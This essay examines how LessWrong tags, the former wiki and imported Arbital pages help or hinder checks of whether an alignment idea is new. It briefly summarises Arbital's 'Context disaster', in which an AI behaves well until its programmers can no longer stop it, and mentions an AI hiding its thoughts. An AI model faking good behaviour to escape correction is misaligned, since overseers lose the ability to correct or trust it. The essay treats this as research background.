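Newcomers' proposals are probably more likely than other posts to have only a broad tag, but this is an inference. Someone could test it by taking 100 AI posts by first-time authors and 100 by established authors from the same year, and counting how many in each group have a tag more specific than "AI". They would also have to judge how many of the posts should have one, since a vague post may fit no specific tag.

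### Calculating what an empty search shows

A search that finds nothing should make a checker more confident that an idea is new. The size of the increase depends on how likely it was, before the search, that an earlier version existed, and on how likely the search was to find one if it did.

Call the first probability *p*. It is the chance, before any search, that an earlier version exists. Call the second *r*, the chance that the search finds the earlier version if there is one. If a truly new idea always gives an empty search, the probability that an earlier version exists after an empty search is

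*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *p*)

It is easier to see why with 100 ideas. Suppose *p* is 0.8, so 80 of the ideas have an earlier version and 20 are new. Suppose *r* is 0.5. The search finds an earlier version for 40 of the 80 and misses the other 40. It also finds nothing for the 20 new ideas. That makes 60 empty searches, and in 40 of them an earlier version exists:

40 / 60 = 67%

The checker started with an 80% chance that somebody had already had the idea. After a search that found nothing, the chance is still two in three. With a much better search, where *r* is 0.9, the search misses only eight of the 80, and the result is

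8 / (8 + 20) = 29%

These values of *p* and *r* are illustrative, since nobody has measured either for LessWrong. The table gives the chance that an earlier version exists even though the search found nothing, for a few other values.

| Chance before the search (*p*) | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9% |
| 80% | 76% | 67% | 29% |
| 95% | 94% | 90% | 66% |

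A high *p* is reasonable for many alignment ideas because the site has so many posts about AI. *PSA* also told potential taggers that they were likely to find more on their favourite topics than they had realised. *p* should be lower for some ideas, such as one that depends on a technique from the past year.

The value of *r* is easy to overestimate. For a search of one tag page to succeed, somebody must have tagged the right post, the checker must get to it in the list, and they must recognise the idea when they read it. If the chances of these are 60%, 90% and 80%, then

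*r* = 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.43

and an empty search lowers an 80% chance only to 69%. To get it down to 10%, *r* would have to be about 0.97. A single tag page is very unlikely to be that good when so many old posts lack specific tags.

An idea with several earlier versions is easier to find, because the search only has to find one of them. If there are three and the search has a 40% chance of finding each, the chance of missing all of them is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. This makes *r* 0.78, and an empty search then lowers an 80% chance that earlier versions exist to 46%. But the calculation assumes that the three posts are missing from the tag page for unrelated reasons. If all three are old, low-karma posts from before the tag existed, they may well all be missing.

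One empty search with *r* at 0.5 lowers the chance of an earlier version from 80% to 67%. A second empty search would lower it to 50% if it is just as good and misses posts for unrelated reasons. Opening a second tag page may lower it much less, because a post that has only the AI tag is missing from both pages.

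## Why do posts on the same idea end up under different tags?

A post can have specific tags and still be missing from the tag page where someone looks for it. Two people often use different words for the same idea, and some LessWrong tags overlap in subject. People also choose tags by name alone, or settle for one so broad that its page is impractical to search.

### Synonyms

A LessWrong user looking for an AI alignment tag found only "AI", with a long list of narrower tags under it, and asked in *Why is there no tag for AI alignment or AI safety?* whether the site used another term. A team member replied that the AI tag was the AI alignment tag, because most discussion of AI on the site was about alignment and the shorter name fitted better on posts and in the front-page filters. The user then asked about aliases, alternative names that lead to the same tag, to spare others the same confusion.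 The answer was "Not at present", although the team had considered the need for them when it rebuilt the tag system.

Another reply was more cautious. No tag covered all of AI alignment and nothing else, and about 12 of the 15 posts with the highest relevance scores under the AI tag were on alignment. The user who had asked knew that anyone could create tags but hadn't created this one because they thought there might be a reason it didn't exist.

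Synonyms can also produce two tags for one idea. In a comment on *New Tag Guidelines*, a user reported creating "Debate (AI safety technique)" and then noticing that "AI safety via debate" already existed. Both tags cover the proposal that AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge. Until somebody notices such a duplicate, posts on the idea can go under either tag. A team member replying to a question under LessWrong's open call wrote that, by default, a tagging system gets "a ton of synonyms of the same concepts" and has no good redirects between them.

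### How often two people choose the same word

Researchers who design computer systems have called this difficulty the vocabulary problem since the 1980s. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied the words that people spontaneously choose for things in five areas of computer use. In every area, two people favoured the same word less than 20% of the time. The researchers' simulations showed that if a system recognises only its designer's favourite word for each thing, 80 to 90% of attempts to use it would fail in many common situations.

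*Are You Designing a 10% Solution?* (Durusau, 2010) lists the data from a 1983 report by the same four researchers. The data included verbs for text-editing operations, descriptions of common objects (much as in the game Password, where players give one-word clues), category names for swap-and-sale listings, and words for main-course recipes. Of these, naming categories for listings is the closest to tagging.

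In *Information Retrieval*, Dumais, one of the four, gives the example of a viewgraph, which other people call a transparency, an overhead, a slide or a foil. A searcher who uses a different word from the author misses the document. Dumais reports that searches in controlled tests routinely missed 50 to 80% of the material known to be relevant, and names this variety of words as a cause.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement on LessWrong. People in the 1987 study came up with words by themselves, whereas a tagger usually picks from existing tags. Many LessWrong authors also read each other's posts, and people who talk to each other come to use the same words. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) describes experiments in which two people who couldn't see each other had to put identical sets of picture cards in the same order. In one such study, people in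 different conversations chose the same term for the same object only 10% of the time, but pairs settled on a term within their conversation and kept it.

Pairs often kept a term they had already used, even when a simpler one would have done. When the set contained several fish, a pair might call one of them "the rainbow fish". The experimenters then removed the other fish, so "the fish" would have been enough, but the pairs still used exactly the same term as before 46 to 52% of the time. People given a new partner were more likely to go back to the plain word.

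Regular LessWrong authors are like partners in a long conversation, who can write "corrigibility" and expect others to understand. A newcomer, or someone who had the idea before the word caught on, might write about an AI that doesn't mind being switched off. The low agreement rates are a better guide for a checker whose words may differ from those of such authors. However, the studies measured people's choice of words, and nobody has measured how often two LessWrong users would give the same post the same tags.

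### How far trained indexers agree

MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database of research papers, labels each paper with terms from a fixed list of subject headings. Mark Funk and Carolyn Reid compared the labels on papers that had been labeled twice. *MeSH indexing based on automatically generated summaries* reports that they found the most agreement on "check tags", which are broad labels for things like whether a study was on humans or animals. People probably agree most on LessWrong's core tags too, since it is easier to agree that a post is about AI than to agree which part of AI alignment it is about.

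The library also has software that suggests headings. According to *12 years on*, which reviews its performance, the software found 56% of the headings that human indexers had chosen in 2014, and 60% of its suggestions matched theirs. So for every 100 headings from the humans, the software chose 56 of the same ones and about 37 others. Taking agreement as the headings both chose, divided by all the headings that either chose,

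agreement = 56 / (100 + 37) = 41%

The review describes the software's consistency with human indexers as comparable to the consistency between indexers in published studies. If so, two trained people working from the same list may agree on roughly half their labels or fewer.

Indexers apply some labels much more accurately than others. *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* (2026) reports that they missed only about 3% of randomised controlled trials, and that about 5% of the papers they labelled as such trials were something else. Of the papers labelled "Overdiagnosis", which means diagnosing conditions that would never have caused harm, 26.8% were really about related ideas such as misdiagnosis, false positive tests or overtreatment.

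Alignment concepts are more like overdiagnosis than randomised trials, because their boundaries are unclear and several of them are similar. LessWrong also relies on volunteers, while MEDLINE's human indexers were professionals with written guidelines, so specific tags on LessWrong are unlikely to be more consistent than MEDLINE's. LessWrong has the advantage that any reader can add a missing tag, but this helps only if the post has readers who know the tags.

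### Overlapping tags

Two tags with different meanings can also cover many of the same posts. In the *Tags Discussion/Talk Thread*, a user asked when to use AI and when to use AI Risk, and suggested renaming the second "AI Strategy" to distinguish them. A team member explained that AI Risk was the narrower tag, for posts about what could go wrong, while AI also covered textbook reviews and explanations of how machine learning systems work.

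The user was mainly concerned about technical safety posts, which seemed to follow no consistent policy, whereas posts about strategy always got the AI Risk tag and posts unrelated to safety got only AI. The reply was that technical safety posts got AI Risk only if they were explicitly about risk. For example, "What failure looks like", an essay on how AI could lead to disaster, had the tag. A post on a version of the prisoner's dilemma that penalizes players for modeling each other didn't, because its connection with AI risk was indirect.

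Under this policy, posts about the same technical idea can get different tags. A post that introduces a method for limiting an AI's influence with two paragraphs on catastrophe may get the AI Risk tag, while a post that presents the same method as a mathematical problem may not. Someone who filters AI-tagged posts by AI Risk would then miss the second post.

Under the open call, another user couldn't tell the Empiricism tag from Philosophy of Science. One person answered that Empiricism was about experiments and holding beliefs that predict something, while many posts in Science were about academia and its institutions. The user then asked whether every Empiricism post would also belong in Philosophy of Science, and suggested that the practical side of empiricism might be an exception. The tag's creator said they had added Empiricism because it was a frequent topic on the site and more specific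 than Philosophy of Science, which had 63 posts at the time. The discussion ended without a rule for choosing between the two tags.

One way to handle overlap is to apply both tags. The user who voted against misplaced posts under Logical Induction also created a broader Logical Uncertainty tag and added it to every post that had the narrower one. A checker who opened the broader page would therefore find everything from the narrower one. The user expected a full collection to take an unusual amount of work, because searching for "logical uncertainty" wouldn't necessarily bring up all the important posts.

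### Tags that people apply by name

In the *Quick Guide to Tagging*, the team asked users to read a tag's description and look at some of its posts before applying it. By July 2020, the team assumed that many people did neither. It warned in the tag guidelines that this could make a tag "drift" from its intended use, and recommended tag names that made the subject very clear.

A team member had already seen people apply the Biology tag to anything that involved a biological system, including posts of no interest to a biologist. They had noticed that when someone created a tag for a narrow subject, others tended to apply it very broadly. If two tags were close in meaning, the team member expected posts to go "haphazardly" into one, the other or both.

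Part of the reason is that a tag's name is much easier to read than its description. A team member guessed that hovering over a tag to see its description takes 10 to 20 times as much effort as skimming its name, and phone users can't hover at all. That guess seems plausible for a tagger choosing from hundreds of names.

People who go by a tag's name without reading its description can broaden the tag's meaning, which only adds irrelevant posts to its page. But they can also keep relevant posts off the page. If the name suggests something narrower than the description, they won't think of using the tag for other posts that belong there, and may vote against it when somebody else does.

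### The breadth of the AI tag

Someone who is unsure which specific tag fits can always choose the AI tag. Its page on the AI Alignment Forum says that anything to do with understanding AI and its effects on civilisation deserves the tag, and lists "AI Safety", "Friendly AI", "AI Governance" and several other terms for the subject.

In September 2025 the tag's page on the Alignment Forum had 3,197 posts but initially showed only 15. Reading all 3,197 at five minutes each would take about 266 hours. LessWrong's list was about six times as long by August 2026, which also supports the view that the Forum's tag pages list only Forum posts. Gwern's complaint that LessWrong lets large categories grow without splitting them applies to both lists.

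The article on the AI page helps narrow the search by listing about 90 more specific tags under headings such as "Basic Alignment Theory" and "Engineering Alignment". But editors wrote this list by hand, and it has gaps. In September 2025 it omitted Aligned AI Proposals, Quantilization and Utility Indifference, all of which were in LessWrong's index in August 2026. Someone with a new proposal for aligning an AI could read the whole list without learning that there is a tag for such proposals.

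The list also doesn't help readers find posts that have only the AI tag, and the page doesn't separate these from posts that somebody has given more specific tags.

### Names, descriptions and links between tags

The team mainly deals with synonyms by giving a tag the name that most people would search for. In the guidelines, it preferred "Emotions" to the more technical "Affect". If a word has several meanings, the name should include a clarification in brackets, as in "Relationships (Romantic)". The main word comes first so that people looking up "Relationships" alphabetically will find the tag.

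A tag's most familiar name may not be its most precise. In the talk thread, a user proposed merging two tags, "Coalitional Instincts" and "Blues and Greens", under the name "Tribalism". ("Blues and Greens" is LessWrong jargon for political factions, after rival groups of chariot-racing fans in the Byzantine Empire.) The person defending "Coalitional Instincts" thought "tribalism" suggested open attacks on the other side, while the tag also covered quieter behaviour, such as taking pride in one's own group's beliefs. People who assumed they knew what "Tribalism" meant might vote to remove posts about this quieter behaviour from the tag.

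A team member replied that people voting to keep a tag tidy were more likely to have read its description than people adding it. The team member was more worried about readers who would never open a tag with an unfamiliar name, and guessed that the name "Coalitional Instincts" cut the number of people who looked at the tag to between a half and a fifth of what it would otherwise have been. The defender eventually leaned towards renaming it. Renaming is probably better for novelty checks too, since a checker can skip some badly sorted posts but has to find the page first.

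Clarifications in brackets can also confuse people choosing a tag. One team member wanted to tag a post about estimating how long tasks take, and found a tag called "Calibration (Probability)". The post was about calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right, but the word "probability" made the team member ask whether the tag fitted. Someone less involved in the site might have left the post untagged. A colleague suspected that a fuller description would have removed the doubt.

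When several names seem suitable, the team recommends putting the alternatives in the tag's description so that people who search the site for them can find the tag. The AI page does this with "AI Alignment" and "AI Safety". The method works only for synonyms the editor thought of, and many descriptions were still very short when the team recommended it.

"See also" links help people who arrive at a neighbouring tag. The guidelines recommend, for example, that Productivity link to the tags for willpower, motivation and akrasia (failing to do what one thinks best). These tags overlap so much that one user found Productivity and Akrasia hard to tell apart, while another thought it was Procrastination that duplicated Akrasia. With the links, someone checking an idea needs to guess only one of the tag names. But an editor has to notice that two tags are related before linking them, which is less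 likely when the tags come from different fields.

### Merging, redirects and aliases

After someone reported the two debate tags, a team member suggested a procedure for such conflicts. People would first decide whether the tags covered the same concept. If so, they would agree on the best name and the team would merge the tags, preferring the one with the more helpful description. If the concepts were different, each description should explain where the tag's scope ends and how it relates to the other tag, and somebody should check the posts under both.

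The team had no tool for merging tags at the time and had to do it by hand, but LessWrong's grading scheme included a "Flagged" grade for tags with a serious problem, such as being a duplicate. The debate tags were probably merged, since the Forum's AI page listed only "Debate (AI safety technique)" in September 2025. Merging solves the problem for a given pair, but someone has to notice the duplication first, which is harder when the two tags have no words in common than when both contain "debate".

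In 2020, renaming a tag gave it a new web address and redirected the old address to it. This kept existing links working but didn't give the tag a second name that people could look up. The redirect could also make it harder to reorganise tags. The user who created Logical Uncertainty had considered renaming Logical Induction instead, but thought the renamed tag would keep its old address, which would be awkward if there was later a separate tag for logical induction. A team member explained that the address would change, but that reusing the old one for another tag would require editing the database by hand.

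It isn't clear whether LessWrong has true aliases for tags in 2026. In September 2025, the AI page still relied on alternative terms in its article, which is weak evidence that the site doesn't have them. A checker can type a known synonym into the search bar and see whether the expected tag comes up.

Aliases would help a great deal if they were plentiful. Another 2010 post, Durusau's *Topic Maps and the “Vocabulary Problem”*, quotes the 1987 study as reporting that long lists of aliases, or indexes weighted by how often people use each word, can raise success rates three to five times. But the same word can be an alias for several things. As Brennan recounts, Furnas and colleagues found that in a system with only 25 commands and many synonyms, two people who used the same word meant the same command only 15% of the time. On LessWrong, "debate" might lead to both the safety technique and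 posts about arguing well. Someone checking whether an idea is new would accept some irrelevant results to find more posts.

### The EA Forum's rule

None of these remedies sets how much discussion of a topic a post needs to get the tag. LessWrong leaves this to users' judgement, and they don't have to tag posts that mention a topic only in passing. The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum's draft guidelines have a clearer test, which is that a post should get a tag if it or its comments contain a "substantive discussion" of the topic. As a very rough guide, the topic should be the main focus of at least one paragraph or five sentences.

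Suppose a post about forecasting AI progress has a comment with a six-sentence proposal for an AI that accepts correction. Under the EA Forum's rule, the post should have a corrigibility tag. A LessWrong user could reasonably leave it off, since the post is about something else. The EA Forum's rule is better for novelty checks because it covers ideas that don't have their own post. It should also make taggers more consistent, although they can still disagree about what a paragraph is mainly about.

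Even if everyone follows the rule, it doesn't cover an idea stated in two sentences, and a tagger has to read the comments to apply it. It also doesn't solve the problem of synonyms, because two people can agree that a topic has had a full paragraph and still look for it under different names. The EA Forum treats broad tags much as LessWrong does. A post with a narrow tag should also get the broader one only if it meets the same standard of relevance for that tag.

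### One idea in three vocabularies

Suppose someone wants an AI to make paperclips but not to turn the whole world into them. Their idea is to give it no credit for more than 100. If *n* is the number of paperclips, then

reward = the smaller of *n* and 100

so 100 paperclips and a million paperclips both earn 100. People from different fields could describe this in very different ways, and the likely tags would differ too:

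| Vocabulary | Description | Likely tag |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | An agent that is satisfied with any outcome worth at least 100 | Satisficer |
| Alignment theory | An AI that does a task without pushing it to extremes | Mild Optimization |
| Machine learning | A reward that stops rising at 100 | Reward Functions |

The second description is looser than the other two, since an AI with a capped reward could still make a million paperclips if it had no reason to stop. A difference like this justifies separate tags, and the creator of the Satisficer tag considered the two subjects distinct. But an author looking for a way to stop an AI from going too far could easily use any of the three descriptions.

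A machine learning researcher with this idea might open Reward Functions, find nothing like it, and miss "Satisficers want to become maximisers", the only one of the seven satisficer posts that already had the Mild Optimization tag. Its title points to a problem that also affects the capped reward. An AI with a 99% chance of making 100 paperclips, and otherwise none, has an expected reward of 99. Acquiring and guarding more factories could raise the chance to 99.9% and the expected reward to 99.9, so the AI still has a reason to acquire them.

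Browsing from the Forum's AI page would have led to only some of the relevant tags. In September 2025 the page listed Mild Optimization and Reward Functions but not Satisficer. Searching for "satisficer" could also have missed posts. One of the seven is called "In praise of maximizing, with some caveats", and another has "satificing", without the second "s", in its web address. The researcher would do best to first describe the idea in all three vocabularies, then search for each description and open each tag.

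## What did Arbital and the old wiki add, and are they linked to later posts?

The name of an idea can also change over time. Some older names for alignment ideas are in articles that LessWrong imported from its own former wiki in 2020 and from Arbital in 2025. Someone checking whether an idea is new may find a clear early version of it in one of these articles. But many of the articles have no list of posts, so they don't show what people have written about the idea since.

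### The old LessWrong wiki

The original LessWrong had a companion wiki on a separate site. In 2020 it still got about 2,000 page views a day, and the team decided to move its contents to LessWrong, where they would appear in the site's own search results. The team imported 573 pages with a total of 266,000 words. LessWrong (2020) lists the pages and describes three ways of handling them:

- Some pages became new tags.
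- If a concept already had a tag, the team merged the old page with it. There were 111 of these pages.
- The rest became wiki-only pages.

The team made a page wiki-only if its concept wasn't notable enough or overlapped heavily with another, or if the page wasn't about a concept in the usual sense. It wanted each cluster of similar concepts to have one tag, with an article linking to the other pages, so that posts wouldn't collect three to five nearly identical tags. A checker who lands on a wiki-only page should therefore look for the cluster's main tag, whose page will have the posts. Moderators can turn a wiki-only page into a tag by ticking a box, and the team invited users to request this.

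The mergers took longer because somebody had to combine two texts by hand. The import had copied each old page's revision history to the tag but left the tag's article unchanged. During this work, a user noticed that some of the old wiki's longer discussions seemed to have disappeared, including one about persuasive technology on the page for "Dark Arts", LessWrong's term for manipulative persuasion. A team member replied that this page was still waiting to be merged. The clean-up ended in November 2020, but volunteers had to choose between conflicting passages, so some of the old text may survive only in a tag's history.

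The history may also contain links that are missing from the current article. A team member recommended removing most links to LessWrong posts from the merged articles, since the list of tagged posts below the article probably included the same posts. Volunteers were to keep a link if the post introduced the term or explained it very well. The remaining links are useful for a novelty check because they may lead to the origin of a term. But if a post never got the tag and its link was removed, the post no longer appears on the page.

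The import also missed some pages. A user asked about "Adversarial process", which they considered a general and widely used idea. Ruben Bloom, who had sorted through about 600 old pages, had left it unmarked in his spreadsheet. He couldn't see why he would have excluded it, and he offered to import it. Another team member didn't expect many of the other leftover pages to be imported, because some were of poor quality, but promised that they would stay readable.

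At least part of the old wiki was still online at its own address in November 2025. One surviving page, LessWrong's *2008 Articles*, lists posts with related concepts beside each. For example, "Taboo Your Words" has "Rationalist taboo" and "Reductionism" beside it. These concepts work much like tags, so they can help someone checking an idea find old posts that lack the right tags today.

### Arbital

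LessWrong describes Arbital as an intended successor to Wikipedia. The project ended in 2017, but by then its users had written a great deal about mathematics and AI alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, wrote about 250,000 words on Arbital, mostly about alignment. That is nearly as many words as in all 573 pages from the old wiki. Other contributors included Nate Soares of MIRI and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

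For several years these articles were easy to miss. Arbital's search broke, its pages loaded slowly or not at all, and people could no longer log in. GreaterWrong hosted a copy of the articles, but readers had to know it existed. Someone who carefully checked an idea's novelty in 2021 by searching only LessWrong could have missed an Arbital article on exactly the same idea.

In February 2025 the LessWrong team worked with MIRI to import Arbital's public pages. Most became wiki-only pages because the team thought they made more sense as articles than as tags. The announcement doesn't explain why, but the criteria from 2020 would lead to the same result. Several of the articles overlap heavily. "Edge instantiation", "Goodhart's Curse" and "Nearest unblocked strategy" all describe how an AI that pursues an imperfect goal very effectively can do something its designers never wanted. As tags,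 they would often belong on the same posts. Another article, "Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals", would make an odd tag because it is a reply to a single argument.

The team also published a reading list of 38 entries, *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*. It chose them for quality and interest, partly using feedback from paid test readers, so the list is a poor guide to the full range of what Arbital covered. The same post links to a version of the Concepts page that highlights the imported articles. Arbital's archived index gives each page's author and usually a one-line description. On LessWrong, finding all the articles by one person is tedious because a user's profile lists their wiki edits one by one.

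### An early idea with no later posts

Arbital's article "Context disaster" shows both the value of these pages and the problem with them. It discusses the common AI safety plan of watching an AI while it is weak and trusting it later if it behaves well. The article compares this to drawing from one barrel to predict what is in another. The draws give statistical guarantees about the first barrel, but not about a second that may be different.

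In the article's main example, programmers train an AI to produce smiles. At first it can do this only by performing its tasks well. Later it discovers that tickling people also works, and the programmers change its goal to rule this out. As it gets smarter, it realises that heroin would make people "happy" by its own definition, but that the programmers would change its goal again if it tried this. So it behaves well until they can no longer stop it.

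The article also puts the problem in mathematical form. Let *V* be the value of an outcome to humans, where 0 is the value of never running the AI. The AI chooses whatever plan best serves its own goal, which may differ from *V*. Two kinds of context disaster then differ in what the AI expects *V* to be while it is still weak:

| | Programmers' early expectation | AI's early expectation | AI's later expectation |
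|---|---|---|---|
| More options, more problems | *V* > 0 | *V* > 0 | *V* < 0 |
| Treacherous turn | *V* > 0 | *V* < 0 | *V* < 0 |

In the first case, the AI's early plan really is good for people, and the trouble starts when it has more options. In the second, the AI knows from the start that its plan will turn out badly for people, and only the programmers are mistaken. This distinction is precise enough for someone with a new proposal to compare the two ideas in detail.

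Near the end, the article also recommends recording all of an AI's thoughts in a form that can't be erased, to catch the first thought about faking good behaviour or hiding its thoughts. This is an early version of the proposal to monitor an AI's reasoning for signs of deception, but someone with that idea would have little reason to look for it under "Context disaster".

The article "Context disaster" has no list of posts below it on either LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. A checker who finds it can conclude that the idea isn't new, but can't see who has since tested it, improved it or argued against it. Tags on a post link to their articles, but wiki-only pages like this one don't appear as tags on posts, so someone reading a recent post on the subject will reach "Context disaster" only if the post links to it.

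### Older and newer names

LessWrong's announcement gives "misgeneralization" as the current term for a context disaster. Other Arbital names also differ from those that people used before or afterwards:

| Name on Arbital | Other name | Evidence that they match |
|---|---|---|
| Context disaster | Misgeneralization | LessWrong's announcement |
| Pivotal event | Pivotal act | The archived index has the first name and the 2025 reading list has the second |
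| Mild optimization | Soft optimization | The article lists the second name as an alternative |
| Type-2 context change | Treacherous turn | The article notes that Nick Bostrom used the second name in his book *Superintelligence* |
| Value alignment theory | AI alignment | The archived index uses both for the field |

The first match is only approximate. Misgeneralization usually means that a system behaves wrongly in conditions unlike those it was trained in. An image classifier that fails on photos taken at night has misgeneralized, but it isn't a context disaster, which involves an AI becoming more capable. An AI that fakes good behaviour until it can escape control is a context disaster, even though it may be following the same plan throughout. Someone who looks up only "misgeneralization" could miss work on deception that "Context disaster" covers.

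"Treacherous turn" is older than Arbital's articles, since it comes from Bostrom's 2014 book. The older of two names can be the one that lasts, so an unfamiliar term on Arbital may not be the idea's original name.

Mild optimization has unusually many names. LessWrong's *Mild optimization* lists 13 alternatives, including "good-not-great optimization" and "optimehzation". Unlike "Context disaster", mild optimization is also a tag with posts. LessWrong's *Mild Optimization*, a history of the tag's use, records that by about May 2024 users had applied it to posts such as "Soft optimization makes the value target bigger" and two on "aspiration-based designs". Someone checking an idea who knew only the Arbital name could find these posts through the tag.

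Several other concepts from the Arbital reading list have tags, including Corrigibility and Utility Indifference. LessWrong's *Quantilization* tag covers a narrower idea related to mild optimization and lists posts from 2015 onwards. At least one of them, on quantilizers and a "conservative cost constraint", also has the Mild Optimization tag. Tags on broader or neighbouring concepts are worth checking whenever an Arbital article has no posts of its own.

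### Lenses and redlinks

Lenses, the tabbed versions of an article, came from Arbital. A LessWrong team member explained their purpose by contrasting them with Wikipedia, where someone who knows a subject well may think they could write a much better page, but the previous author will often try to undo their rewrite. With lenses, they can write their own version and leave the original alone. The most-liked lens comes first, so a better version can eventually take the original's place.

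A lens may contain an idea that isn't in the main article, so a checker should open every tab. The GreaterWrong mirror of Arbital has no menu for switching between lenses. The archived index may help because it separately lists pages such as "Mindcrime" and "Mindcrime: Introduction", which look like two versions of one subject.

Redlinks are red links to pages that nobody has written yet. Arbital's writers used them to mark concepts they hadn't explained. On LessWrong, an editor makes one by linking to a wiki address that has no page. A redlink shows that somebody had a concept in mind and gives the checker another term to search for, but it isn't an earlier version of the idea because it contains only a name.

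Some of Arbital's links broke during the import. In August 2026, the LessWrong copy of "Context disaster" still contained "alignment_difficulty" and "context_change" where links or ordinary words should have been. A reader had complained below the article about "null Arbital links" that didn't even lead to unfinished pages.

Arbital also had notes that aren't in the LessWrong article. At the end of "Context disaster", the mirror has reminders to write about "cognitive steganography", which presumably means an AI hiding some of its thoughts inside others, and to discuss whitelisting as a way to address the first kind of context disaster. These notes are too brief to count as full proposals, but someone working on either subject would want to know that an Arbital author had already connected it with context disasters.

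### How to date an idea on an imported page

The date at the top of an imported article can be wrong by many years. LessWrong's page on mild optimization has a "last edit" date of 19 February 2025. A checker who has thought of an AI that paints one car pink and then stops would find that example in the article, and might conclude from the date that the idea was new in 2025.

According to the tag's revision history (LessWrong, 2020), the user TurnTrout wrote a short description of mild optimization on 6 August 2020. TurnTrout described it as a way to reduce the effects of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working well once people aim for it. On 28 December, another user, plex, added a link to Arbital's article, so that article must have existed by then. The description doesn't mention the pink car, so that example must have come from somewhere else.

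The current LessWrong article on mild optimization came from Arbital. Its opening has the same wording as Arbital's *Mild optimization* on the GreaterWrong mirror, and the reading list dates the best of Arbital's writing to around 2015–2017. The February 2025 edit was probably the import.

The tagged posts go back further still. LessWrong's *Mild Optimization*, which lists them from oldest to newest, starts with "The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It" from September 2011 and "Satisficers want to become maximisers" from October 2011. The checker would have to read both to see whether they contain the same idea or only a related one. In summary:

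| Evidence | Date |
|---|---|
| Last edit on LessWrong | February 2025 |
| First description of the tag | August 2020 |
| Arbital article | About 2015–2017 |
| Oldest posts with the tag | September and October 2011 |

The tag's history also shows that an old post can get a tag years after publication. The user Roger Dearnaley applied Mild Optimization to the September 2011 post around 2023, so someone who checked the tag's page in late 2020 wouldn't have found the post there.

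To get an exact date for an Arbital article, a checker needs an archived record of the page. For example, the record for *Arbital* (2015), the wiki's page about itself, shows that Alexei Andreev created it on 30 March 2015 and that the final version is the 33rd, from 8 August 2016. The log continues until September 2019, but its last entries are proposed edits that never replaced that version.

The record has only the text of the final version, so an idea in it could have been there from the start or added in the last edit. A checker can safely conclude only that the idea was on the page by August 2016, and would need a copy from March 2015 to show that it was there then. The idea may also be older than the page, because some Arbital pages, including a collection by Nate Soares, were copies of posts from other blogs.

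"Context disaster" is harder to date because the mirror shows no creation date. One of its examples is the question of whether an electron has the same mass before and after 1 January 2017. The author may have chosen that date because it was close to the time of writing, which would fit the years when people wrote on Arbital, but this is weak evidence.

Parts of *Context disaster* may also be older than others. GreaterWrong's copy of the LessWrong page includes a long passage that follows the word "comment" in the Arbital mirror and was probably an earlier draft that the author had hidden. The passage explains the term "type-2 context change" and connects it with Bostrom's "treacherous turn". The Alignment Forum version leaves the passage out but still uses the term once near the end, so a checker who reads only that version won't find it explained.

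### Links to current research since 2025

The imported pages don't seem to have changed much to reflect current research. The August 2026 copy of "Context disaster" still has a footnote with a request for a better name, 18 months after LessWrong gave one in its announcement, and it doesn't contain the word "misgeneralization". The opening of the Alignment Forum's page on mild optimization still had Arbital's wording in June 2026. Other imported pages may have changed more, and readers could check their histories for edits after February 2025.

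LessWrong's editing rules may be part of the reason. The site invited people to improve unfinished pages and write missing ones, but set a much higher standard for edits to the best Arbital articles, especially those in a single author's voice. This protects the original wording, which helps date an idea, but it may also discourage people from adding later names and references to the articles that need them most. A new lens could link an old article to recent work without changing the original.

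LessWrong preserved Arbital's prerequisites, reading paths and relationships between pages in a limited, read-only form, and in 2025 users couldn't add them to new pages. For example, "Context disaster" had "Advanced safety" as its parent page on Arbital, but users couldn't give a new article on misgeneralization the same parent.

Readers can comment on imported pages, but the site doesn't encourage discussion of the ideas there. One reader wanted to argue with a passage in the article on instrumental and terminal goals, but clicking the comment button hid the article and brought up a prompt to propose changes to the page. A team member agreed that the wording should change, but thought comments should be less prominent on wiki pages than on posts because many would become outdated.

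The best connection between the older and newer names is the reading list, which uses "misgeneralization" in its description of "Context disaster" and links to the article. Someone who searches LessWrong for the modern term could therefore find the article, but a reader who starts from the article must already know or guess the modern term to look for a tag with later posts.

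## Can a newcomer trace an earlier version of an idea through the tags?

A newcomer to LessWrong often knows neither the old name of an idea nor the current one, so they have to find the tag from their own description of the idea. Three well-known alignment ideas are good tests of this: an AI that accepts being switched off, an AI that only answers questions, and an AI that stops once a result is good enough. All three are easy cases for the tags, because each idea is popular enough to have a tag and an article. A fourth idea, an AI that wants people to switch it off, is newer and harder to trace.

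### The targets and the steps

Each search needs a target before it starts, since otherwise almost any related post could count as a success.

For the idea of an AI that accepts being switched off, the earlier version to find is in *Corrigibility*, a 2015 workshop paper by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues. *Corrigibility* looks for a way to score outcomes that gives an AI no reason either to stop people from pressing its shutdown button or to make them press it. A tag page lists only posts, so the newcomer has to look for the LessWrong post in which Nate Soares presented this work in October 2014, "Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)", where "FAI" stands for friendly AI.

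For the idea of an AI that only answers questions, the earlier version to look for is Holden Karnofsky's argument for "tool AI". Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity recommender GiveWell, made the argument in May 2012 in a long critique of the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. In the passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he gives the example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but has no "utility" that it tries to maximise.

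Stuart Armstrong restated the distinction five days later in *Tools versus agents*. Both kinds of AI work out which action would best achieve a goal. A tool then shows the user that action, its likely effects and some alternatives, while an agent carries it out. In Armstrong's example, an AI asked to prevent human suffering comes up with two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make people young and immortal. If a tool shows a person both plans, that person can reject the killing, but an agent might go ahead with it.

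A newcomer whose idea is an AI that stops once a result is good enough would be looking for Jessica Taylor's 2015 work on quantilizers. She posted "Quantilizers maximize expected utility subject to a conservative cost constraint" on LessWrong that September.

The search itself has five steps:

1. Look for the newcomer's own words among the tag names.
2. Go through the AI page's list of specific tags for a likely match.
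3. Open the tag's page.
4. Read the article and follow its links.
5. Scan the 15 posts above the "Load More" button.

### An AI that accepts being switched off

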